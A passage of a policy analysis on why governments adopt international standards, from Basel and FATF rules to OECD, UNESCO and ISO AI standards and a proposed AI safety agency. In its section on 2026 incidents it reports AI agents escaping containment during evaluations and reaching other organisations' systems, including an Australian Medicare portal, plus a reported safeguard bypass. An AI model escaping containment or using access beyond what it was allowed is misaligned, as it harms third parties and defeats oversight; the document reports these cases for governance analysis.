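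| What refusal brings | No such advantage | Public listing, and possibly slower, dearer or fewer banking links |
| Freedom to choose parts | Considerable | Little, because too many failing ratings can lead to listing |

A government that adopts standards for a reward can stop when going further is no longer worthwhile, as Kenya did. A government that faces a penalty for falling below a threshold has less choice, and it has good reason to prioritize whatever the assessors will rate. Small states complain about this. Morse mentions the argument that a country like Fiji may have little financial crime and a small civil service but must still have the same laws as everyone else.

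The reward for adopting a standard can turn partly into a penalty for staying out. Once 90 out of 100 outsiders are adopting Basel II, a country gains little distinction by joining them, but staying out might make investors wonder what is wrong with its banks, even though no government or agency has threatened anybody.

"Voluntary" is still a fair description of the Basel rules for countries outside the Committee, though IMF advice makes it less accurate in some cases. For FATF's recommendations, the word is legally accurate but misleading in practice. A state can refuse them without breaking any duty to FATF, but most states would risk losing access to foreign banks by doing so, and many of them had no part in writing the rules. This coercion through markets resembles the pressure on food exporters to meet European limits, except that FATF's members created the list deliberately to change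 other states' laws.

### Whether the standards reduced harm

Adoption on this scale ought to have made banking safer and crime harder to finance, but the evidence for either is thin.

The 1988 accord was in force almost everywhere when the global financial crisis began in 2007, and the banks at the centre of the crisis were mostly in countries that had helped write the accord. The crisis could have been worse without it. The benefit is more doubtful in the poorer countries that adopted Basel II and III, because the rules fit their banks badly. If a regulator with a small staff has to administer a complicated standard, it may also have less time for ordinary bad loans.

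Terrorist financing is a little easier to study than money laundering because researchers can count attacks. Morse reports that countries had fewer and less deadly attacks after adopting comprehensive laws. She does not claim that the laws caused this, because a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other measures too. There are no good data on the total amount of money laundering, so nobody can say whether it has fallen. FATF has started to look at how much criminal money countries freeze or recover, but this shows only part of the problem.

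Some compliance also seems to exist only on paper. In field experiments, researchers contacted banks around the world while posing as customers who should have aroused suspicion. Many banks, including some in the leading financial centres, were willing to serve them, and mentioning FATF's rules made no significant difference. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, at an economic cost.

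That cost falls partly on people who have nothing to do with crime. Small countries reach the international payment system through accounts at larger foreign banks, and many of those banks have withdrawn. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. Vanuatu and Nauru each went through a period when no foreign bank would serve them. Banks have withdrawn because of other regulations, including Basel III, as well as the cost of checking customers. Lagarda and Verastegui add that customers who can't use banks may turn to informal transfers or digital currencies, which are harder for the authorities to monitor.

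FATF has recognised some of these problems and has told banks not to cut off whole groups of customers, but it cannot force them to comply. Its latest round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, puts more emphasis on whether a country's rules work. That should make it harder for countries to comply only on paper, but effectiveness is difficult to judge because governments still do not agree on what an effective system looks like.

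## What states have done with international AI standards so far

Nearly every government has endorsed at least one international standard on AI, and some of the largest jurisdictions have copied part of one into law. There is much less evidence that any standard has changed how a company builds or releases its most capable models. The four most important standards are all non-binding.

| Standard | Issued by | Addressed mainly to | Content |
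|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles (2019) | OECD | Governments, and anyone who builds or runs AI | Five broad principles, five policy recommendations and shared definitions |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture | Governments | Ethical principles and policy advice |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct (2023) | The G7 governments | Organisations developing advanced AI | Steps to find, reduce and report risks |
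| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Two non-governmental standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Organisations that build or use AI | Requirements for managing AI work |

### A definition that many laws share

Legislators have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system far more than any other part of these texts. The current version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the AI Principles, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments.

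Custis, Walker and colleagues, in *Lineage Entries*, trace the definition of AI in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal work on AI, to the OECD's 2019 wording. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights use a version of the OECD's November 2023 revision, according to OECD (2024). Most AI bills in US states use nearly the same wording, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from OECD texts.

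The convenience of a shared definition is a more likely reason for this pattern than a need to borrow expertise, because the United States and the EU were among the first to use the wording and have plenty of experts of their own. With a shared definition, a company that sells the same product in 30 countries doesn't have to check separately in each one whether the product counts as AI. Vietnam's bank regulators valued the Basel rules as a common language for a similar reason.

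BSA, a software industry association whose members include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD definition in 2023 comments on an AI bill. This was a demand from vendors, but they made it directly to legislators and attached no contract or loan. Its effect is unclear because Congress had already used the definition three years earlier.

The definition's quality is a less convincing reason for its success. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who contributed to *Lineage Entries*, argues that the revised version is confusing and broad enough to cover traditional weather forecasting. She knows of no practitioners who use it. Company lawyers may value shared wording that engineers find unhelpful, but legislators seem to have adopted the definition largely because other governments had.

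Copying a definition can also leave a country with outdated wording. The US act still has the 2019 wording, which refers to "human-defined objectives" and does not mention generated content, and some later federal documents cite an even older definition from a 2018 defence law. A shared definition does little to align the rules that use it. The EU attaches detailed duties to AI systems, while the US act mainly organises the government's own work.

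### Why governments joined the OECD Principles

Like the OECD's rules for export lenders, the AI Principles are only a political commitment. The number of governments adhering to them has barely grown since July 2021, when it was 46, according to White & Case's *AI Watch*. The OECD now counts 47. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field* puts the number of adherents outside the OECD at ten, which would make a total of 48.

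States that adhere to the Principles can gain a say in a joint programme of research and policy by joining the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a country that wants to join must adhere to the Principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, be able to nominate experts, and pay €20,000 a year. Malta and Saudi Arabia had both adhered before they became members in February 2026 (OECD).

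Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to influence international AI standards and attract investment, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*, though the article quotes no official giving those reasons. Some African politicians also promoted the Basel banking rules to attract investment. GPAI membership cannot fully explain why states adhere to the OECD AI Principles. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine adhered but are not GPAI members, while India, Senegal and Serbia were already members but were not on the OECD's 2023 list of adherents.

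The best record of governments' own reasons is a questionnaire that the OECD sent to national delegates in December 2023. Most who answered reported benefits from adhering to the OECD AI Principles. Several valued alignment with other countries, and several said the Principles had given them a foundation for a national AI strategy. These answers are consistent with both the legitimacy and the borrowed-expertise explanations for adoption. However, they may come from a small and friendly group, because two of the OECD's charts are based on only 17 and seven replies, and the governments were answering the organisation that wrote the Principles.

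Governments complained mainly that they had trouble turning such general principles into practical measures, and some lacked money or people who understood AI. They asked for detailed guidelines, training, technical standards, certification and help with drafting policies. So governments want the kind of expertise that a Codex limit or an IAEA guide supplies, but the Principles do not provide it.

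There is only weak evidence that governments have applied the OECD AI Principles. By January 2024, adherents and the EU had reported 850 AI policy initiatives to the OECD, and 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. The OECD treats this as evidence that governments are implementing the Principles. But the Principles recommend steps such as investing in AI research and training workers, which most governments would probably have taken anyway as the technology became more important. Governments also describe their own initiatives, and counting them does not measure their effects.

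The link between the OECD AI Principles and national policy is clearer where a government used the text itself. Denmark and Ireland put the Principles into guidelines for their public sectors, and South Korea used them in its AI ethics standards. These are cases of adoption because the content entered national guidance, but the OECD's report does not establish whether officials follow that guidance.

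### UNESCO's assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation has far more endorsements. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) notes that all 193 member states approved it in November 2021. The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, was not a member at the time. It is also hard to learn much about any single government from a unanimous vote, since a government gives up almost nothing by approving a non-binding text along with everyone else.

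A government shows more interest when it completes a readiness assessment, a UNESCO tool for finding out how prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation, including its laws, institutions and infrastructure. In a report on Chile, UNESCO mentioned work under way with more than 50 countries. That figure includes unfinished assessments, so fewer countries had completed one.

Several of the countries that have published a UNESCO AI readiness assessment have small or stretched administrations. Bangladesh, which relied heavily on Russian experts to regulate its nuclear plant, published one in November 2025. The Maldives was the first South Asian country to complete and publish one, and its findings included gaps in regulation, infrastructure and education, according to Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment*. The United Nations Development Programme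 (UNDP), which runs a separate kind of assessment, completed 26 between 2024 and 2026 and had ten more in progress, partly in response to government requests, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026).

Of all the AI standards, UNESCO's best fits the explanation that states adopt standards to borrow expertise. The fit is loose, because Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia have also taken part and have plenty of experts. Funding may have influenced which countries went first. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the readiness assessments in Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal. It also supported India's, which the government released at an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. India's decision to present the report to visiting ministers suggests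 that it also cared about its reputation.

Laws or agencies that exist because of an assessment are hard to find. El Salvador carried out its assessment with an existing national AI agency, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Cambodia was already preparing legislation when it completed its own, according to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Chile is a better candidate, because its assessment was meant to guide an update of its national AI policy. The government published a new policy in May 2024 and sent an AI bill to Congress the same month. But Chile had planned the update before it had the assessment's results, as the UAE had with its rules on nuclear fines.

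UNESCO's assessments also put less pressure on a government than the IAEA's peer reviews, which measure a country against specific requirements. UNESCO works with the government to produce a more general diagnosis.

### Codes and management standards for companies

The Hiroshima Process code applies to companies, so a government can endorse it without changing its own practices. G7 leaders started the process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and endorsed the code that December. Like the OECD and UN principles, it puts no legal obligation on businesses, as White & Case points out.

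In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer questions about how they follow the G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to publish answers. Each company describes its own practices, so readers cannot tell from the reports how well it carries them out. Companies have good reasons to take part, since a report takes little work, reassures customers and may weaken the case for binding rules.

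Japan has used the code in its own guidelines for businesses, which are also voluntary. Because Japan launched the process, its example is poor evidence of why a state that did not help write the code would adopt it. It is also unclear whether any government requires companies to report under the framework before they can sell to the public sector, which would give the framework much more force.

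ISO/IEC 42001 sets out in more detail how an organisation should manage its AI work, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it reviews its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things. But a company could meet the standard and still release a dangerous model, because the standard doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

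*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that the technical standards of bodies such as ISO are mostly voluntary but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The US state of Colorado came close to giving ISO/IEC 42001 that kind of legal weight. Its 2024 AI act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. According to Custis and colleagues, companies that followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the US government's AI risk framework, would have had some legal protection. The standard would have helped companies defend themselves, much as IAEA standards can help governments.

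The act never took effect. Technology companies objected to its cost, and many warned that it would drive business out of Colorado (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). The governor had also asked legislators to reduce its economic impact, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. In May 2026 he signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027 and no longer requires companies to carry out impact assessments or take reasonable care to prevent discrimination (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It also removes the legal defences and the obligation to maintain a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies have little use for a standard as a defence against breaching a duty that the law no longer imposes.

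In the EU, by contrast, European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. This presumption resembles the protection a government gets from following Codex, but it applies to companies and comes from regional standards. ISO's work may still influence the European standards, because ISO and the European bodies cooperate closely.

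Customers may do more than governments to encourage companies to adopt AI standards. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* claims that large companies now expect suppliers to meet ISO/IEC 42001. Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it gains if readers believe this, but the claim is plausible. A buyer that cannot judge a supplier's AI can at least ask for a certificate, much as foreign investors look for the Basel name.

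### Joint testing by AI institutes

By August 2024, Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United States had each set up an institute that tests advanced AI models, and the EU's AI Office did similar work, according to Fort. That November the institutes formed an international network, whose founding members also included Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea. In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

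The network's members have tested models together. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model from Meta and compared the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These exercises help the institutes find out whether a difference in results comes from the model or from how each institute tested it.

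This is the closest governments have come to a shared method for judging a model's safety, but it is not yet a standard. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) points out that small changes in a test's wording can considerably change how a model performs, and cites the British institute's own warning that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. It is unclear whether any member has written a jointly developed test into its national rules.

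Most members of the network are rich countries with their own experts, so they exchange expertise more than they borrow it. Working together also gives each institute a reason to keep up with the others, though the exercises examine companies' models, not how well governments regulate them.

If the network turned its methods into standards, other countries might not accept them easily. Fort compares several groups that could write AI safety standards. A small group of like-minded countries, most of which now belong to the network, would have speed and expertise but little legitimacy elsewhere. ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI, which includes countries such as Brazil, Egypt and India, has more legitimacy, but Fort rates it low on speed and expertise. Basel and FATF standards also began in small groups but still spread, helped by investors and banks.

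### What the standards leave open

States' adoption of AI safety standards so far is a limited guide to how they would treat stricter ones, because most existing standards require so little. Under the OECD's safety principle, for example, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks, and people should be able to override or shut down a harmful system. The principle does not define an unreasonable risk or explain how to test for one. It would belong in the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals, but it has no equivalent of the IAEA's Safety Requirements beneath it. Scholefield and colleagues note more generally that many international AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

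Even the popular definition covers only part of what a safety standard would need, because it defines an AI system, such as a chatbot, while the most serious dangers may come from the underlying model. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. The distinction can decide who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material because it blamed the components they had added rather than the underlying model.

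The EU and the US set different computing thresholds for regulating the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Both jurisdictions had used the OECD's definition of "AI system", but the OECD's Principles contained no threshold to copy. A lower threshold covers more companies, so governments have more reason to argue about the threshold than about the definition.

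A standard that required a model to pass a test before release would cost developers even more. Writing a strategy or setting up a management procedure mostly takes staff time, but failing a safety test could keep a product off the market for months. Colorado's legislators dropped even the requirement to run a risk-management programme before it took effect, so a rule that could block a release would probably meet much stronger resistance.

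## Which reasons to adopt would hold for AI standards from an international agency

By early December 2026, no international agency was issuing safety standards for AI the way the IAEA does for nuclear power, and governments did not appear to have opened formal negotiations on one. In September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed an appeal about frontier AI models, the most capable models at any given time. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The appeal is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI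 models* (2026).

Supporters have not agreed on what the institution would look like. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN's role, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Singapore's foreign minister suggested such a convention, and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union. In October, about 400 scientists asked for a body to oversee containment standards, which are rules for isolating a model from outside systems during testing, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*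 (2026).

The UN itself is a disputed venue. On 25 November, one of its committees approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, so only 43% of participating countries supported a text that was mostly about where to hold discussions. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

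The closest thing to a new agency is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai and founded in July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). It has since grown to 38 founding members, and in November China became the first to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Its tasks include sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research projects, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, 2026). Those listed tasks do not include writing safety standards, although WAICO could take that up later.

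A smaller group met at France's initiative on 9 November. Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards, but did not create an agency. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

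An agency could take years to set up. States have been discussing autonomous weapons for 14 years, and in November they gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A voluntary safety standard for civilian AI should be easier to agree on than limits on weapons. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). That is a stronger objection to an agency that inspects than to one that writes standards, since governments use Codex's limits even though Codex has no control over the world's food.

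### Why the proposals expect states to adopt

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest account of why states would adopt an agency's standards. It proposes an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" and gives three reasons: international standards would save national regulators the work of identifying the rules they need, create normative pressure to adopt safety measures, and make international frameworks easier to develop. The first reason is borrowed expertise, and the second is a form of legitimacy. The third resembles the convenience that led legislators to share the OECD's definition of AI.

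Ho and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, and count getting states to take part among the proposal's main difficulties. They suggest giving access to AI technology or computing power only to states that take part. States could also refuse AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

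*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops that last idea by proposing an international organisation that certifies whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. A state could still refuse to join, but it would lose trade, which makes the scheme closer to the FATF's lists than to the IAEA's standards. Trager also helped write the paper by Ho and colleagues, so neither proposal is independent support for the other.

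The 2026 appeals are less detailed. The September signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which would be a reason for poorer states to join. Singapore's minister argued that shared rules give countries the confidence to move faster. Stubb thinks guardrails would benefit both the United States and China. He may be right, but each country could mainly want them to apply to the other.

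### Borrowed expertise

A state can borrow expertise from an agency if the agency has knowledge the state lacks and that knowledge stays valid long enough to be worth copying. Most states lack knowledge about advanced AI models, since only a few governments have institutes that can test them, but it is less certain that an agency would have it.

The IAEA can draw on experienced regulators, but AI companies hold much of the equivalent knowledge about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, restrict their models' advanced cyber capabilities to trusted users, and each decides who qualifies, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. An agency would need to learn from the companies which safeguards work. In Paris, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, but to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate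 and proportionate to the risk".

Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train when states begin writing a standard for models with its capabilities. If they finish four years later, a developer could by then train an equally capable model for about $1 million. The standard would have to cover far more developers than its drafters had in mind.

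An agency could deal with part of this problem by separating general duties from technical detail. A duty to isolate models under test from outside systems might last for years, while the list of tests would need frequent revision. But states new to nuclear power got most of their technical detail from the vendor country, and the same could happen with AI. A state that only uses models built elsewhere might take its general rules from the agency and the detail from the EU's AI Act or Californian law, both of which already impose binding duties on developers.

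Test results from elsewhere may be more useful to a regulator than rules from elsewhere. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, in a public repository. A regulator that cannot test a model could at least read how it performed, provided the findings are published while people are still using the model.

### The incidents of 2026 and the search for legitimacy

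AI agents gained access to other organizations' systems several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, though a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that a configuration error had given agents under evaluation access to the internet, and that they had reached third parties' systems.

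Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said researchers had long warned that loss of control could occur when an AI system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He thought all three had come together in a real system that summer, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

These incidents gave governments a reason to want a standard, but mostly one for other states to adopt. As Biometric Update points out, they all happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, so a rule that only required tests before release would not have prevented them. A containment standard might have, but the developer state, where companies build and test the most capable models, would have to enforce it. Even if Australia copied such a standard into its own law, its Medicare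 portal would be no safer from a test run in another country. Albanese signed the September appeal, which makes sense for a government that needs other states to act.

Following an international agency's standard could help a state whose companies develop AI reassure countries those companies have alarmed, as IAEA standards helped Japan reassure some governments about Fukushima. A company's report on its own containment is unlikely to be enough to reassure them.

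Adopting a standard reassures others only if they trust the body that wrote it. The UN vote suggests that many governments would not automatically trust a UN body to write one. WAICO has the opposite weakness, since no G7 or EU country was among its first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. If several groups issued competing standards, a government could choose whichever one it already met, and its choice would reassure few people.

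### What courts and trade panels would make of compliance

Complying with a standard would probably give an AI company a stronger legal defence than it gives a nuclear operator, which is liable even without fault. In an ordinary negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and compliance with a recognised standard is evidence that it did.

Following a standard is not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for losses in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most tugs at the time had none either. The judges thought that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt sensible precautions. Standards that go out of date quickly are weaker defences, because a claimant could use the same argument against an AI company that followed a two-year-old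 containment standard while knowing of a better method.

Companies might ask their governments to adopt an agency's standard so that courts have something definite to apply. The governments that signed in Paris accepted that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and said that clarifying this would give companies legal certainty.

Governments themselves face less legal risk. The International Court of Justice linked non-binding norms to due diligence in a case about environmental harm, and it is unclear how far that reasoning extends to a runaway AI agent. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the Court held more generally that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. After the incidents of 2026, a developer state would find it harder to claim that it did not know of the danger.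 But Australia would struggle to show significant damage from the Medicare incident. It would also struggle to get the Court to hear its case, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986 and China has never given such acceptance.

Trade law would protect an importing state only in some cases. The SPS Agreement is unlikely to cover AI. A car or medical device containing AI would normally come under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, so a safety rule that followed an agency's standard could have a presumption in its favour. A model that people use over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The WTO's services agreement requires members to take account of international standards when judging some technical rules, but contains no such presumption.

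Who wrote the standard would also matter. In 2012, ruling on a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard counts as international under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade only if the body that issued it is open to all WTO members. A UN agency would probably meet this requirement. The network of AI institutes has more of the necessary expertise but might not qualify.

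The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would be harder to defend, because they treat goods differently by origin. A state would probably have to rely on an exception, such as the one for national security. A future convention could solve the problem by giving the agency's standards legal weight, as the SPS Agreement did for Codex standards, but governments would then have more reason to fight over their content.

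### Substitutes for the reactor vendor and the lender

Reactor vendors and lenders have some reason to care about the host country's rules, because a plant needs a local licence and often a long-term loan. An AI model needs neither. People can use it over the internet as soon as the company lets them, or they can download its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and run it on their own machines, after which nobody can recall the weights.

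Ho and colleagues suggest that AI developers might be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable rules. A developer could worry about misuse or theft, but it gains revenue from each extra country and can keep the model on its own servers, so it probably has less reason than a reactor vendor to ask about the local regulator.

Chip suppliers are the closest substitute for lenders. Advanced chips and cloud computing come from a few countries, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict exports to China. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have let some data-centre operators abroad buy more chips if they met American security requirements, but a new administration dropped it that May. A similar rule could use an international agency's standards. It would affect countries that want large data centres of their own, but not those content to use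 models running elsewhere. The exporting government would also set the conditions, which in 2025 reflected American security concerns more than any international view of safe AI.

Banks that finance data centres could ask borrowers to meet a standard, but they mainly need to know that the building will have electricity and paying tenants. The tenants may replace their models many times before the loan is repaid. EXIM fixes the edition of each standard when it approves the financing. A similar condition for AI would be out of date for most of the loan, so the contract would have to require compliance with whatever edition was current.

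Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when a client's system does harm. They could charge less to companies that meet a recognised standard. To set the right discount, they would need a record of losses, but AI systems change so fast that past losses may be a poor guide to the risks of new models. Governments could strengthen the incentive by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the nuclear liability treaties do for reactor operators.

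Public procurement looks more promising than finance, because a government can quickly require every ministry to buy only from suppliers that meet the agency's standard, usually without a new law. That would count as adoption, and it would give companies that want the contracts a reason to comply. A small state buys too little to influence a large developer on its own, but several could use the same standard in their contracts. The buyer would be making demands of the vendor, the reverse of the nuclear cases.

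### Who would admit foreign reviewers

Peer reviewers could examine either a government's AI regulator or the models themselves. Reviews of the regulator would resemble the IAEA's reviews of nuclear regulators. The team would check whether the regulator has legal powers, enough staff and a working inspection programme, and would not need to see a model's weights.

China and Britain have both hosted such reviews of their civilian nuclear regulators despite having nuclear weapons, so military secrecy is not always an obstacle. But a nuclear power plant is physically separate from a weapons programme, whereas a hospital and an army might use versions of the same AI model. A government could reasonably fear that reviewers would learn something of military value. The United States and Russia both want fewer restrictions on developing AI weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times, so either is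 unlikely to be an early host.

Reviewing models would also raise commercial objections, because a company's training methods and weights are among its most valuable property. Ho and colleagues suggest that security protocols and automated monitoring could let inspectors check large training runs without exposing secrets, but they warn that negotiations over verification are always fraught and often fail.

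The states most likely to host reviews are those with little to hide and those that already test models together, such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Even these states may not want to be compared closely. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Some countries also lack a regulator to review. The US federal government, for example, relies on a voluntary process for preventing harm from the most capable models.

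### Which states could apply pressure

FATF's lists work through banks. Cloud providers and chipmakers could play the same role in AI, but only if they faced a penalty, such as a fine at home, for serving a badly regulated country. Some powerful state would have to create that penalty.

The United States has the most leverage. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after a reported bypass of their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The order had nothing to do with other countries' rules, but importing states learned from it how quickly they could lose a service they depended on. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group formed in late 2025 to secure AI supply chains, which the EU has joined, according to Зеркало.az's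 *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The United States seems unlikely to use this leverage to support an agency's standards while it objects to a UN text about discussions.

The EU can press foreign companies because they want to sell to its large market, but it would probably press them to follow its own law. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.az. China can offer technology and training through WAICO, which it has invited the European Commission to join, but it has not tied that help to a safety standard.

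Each of the three could thus spread its own rules more easily than an agency's. They would have a reason to back a common standard if it closely matched their existing requirements, or if they no longer wanted their companies to face three sets of rules. None is well placed to press the others. If the United States stayed uncertified under the scheme of Trager and colleagues, for example, members would have to refuse a large share of American goods, and few governments could manage that.

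### An importing state with a small regulator

Suppose a country of six million people has an AI regulator with 12 staff, two of whom can test a model. Companies release ten important models a year, and a proper test of each takes three people six weeks. Testing them all would take 180 person-weeks a year, but the two specialists can supply only about 88. Even if they did nothing else, they could test fewer than half of the models. These figures are invented, but nuclear regulators in Bangladesh or Belarus would recognize the shortage.

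This country's main reason to adopt the standards would be access to outside expertise. If an agency published comparable test results, and the specialists spent two person-weeks studying each model's results, they would need only 20 person-weeks in total. They could spend the other 68 checking how hospitals and banks use the models, which nobody abroad will do for them.

Legitimacy would matter when the government itself uses AI. If an AI agent wrongly stopped somebody's benefits, officials who had followed a recognised standard when buying and supervising it would have a stronger case in court. The wider duty of due diligence towards other states would matter less, unless the country hosts data centres from which agents could do harm abroad.

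Vendors and lenders are unlikely to insist on the standard, although a chip supplier could require it of a government that wants a large data centre. The regulator could easily accept peer review because it has few secrets, and it might welcome a written finding that two specialists are too few.

Outside pressure could push a country in different directions if it needs American chips, European customers and Chinese training. Kazakhstan is an early example of how a government might respond. It signed both the WAICO agreement and the September appeal. Signing both was easy because neither yet requires it to follow a safety standard.

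This country would probably adopt the agency's standard early and nearly whole, including rules for laboratories it does not have. Those rules would be harmless but would make its record of adoption look better than its practice. The parts on purchasing and using AI could make a difference if the regulator had the staff to apply them.

### A developer state

The same reasons are much weaker for the United States. Its companies already know more about frontier models than an agency would, although its government may know less than they do. Shared test methods would make results from other countries' institutes easier to use, but the United States can get those methods through the existing network of institutes.

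Legitimacy gives the United States a better reason to adopt an international standard. OpenAI's agent entered the systems of Australia, a close ally, and adopting a recognised containment standard would help the United States show that it had acted on the problem. So far it has preferred a domestic answer, a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that six companies signed in September and that has no formal enforcement mechanism. The United States faces little legal risk if it does nothing beyond the accord.

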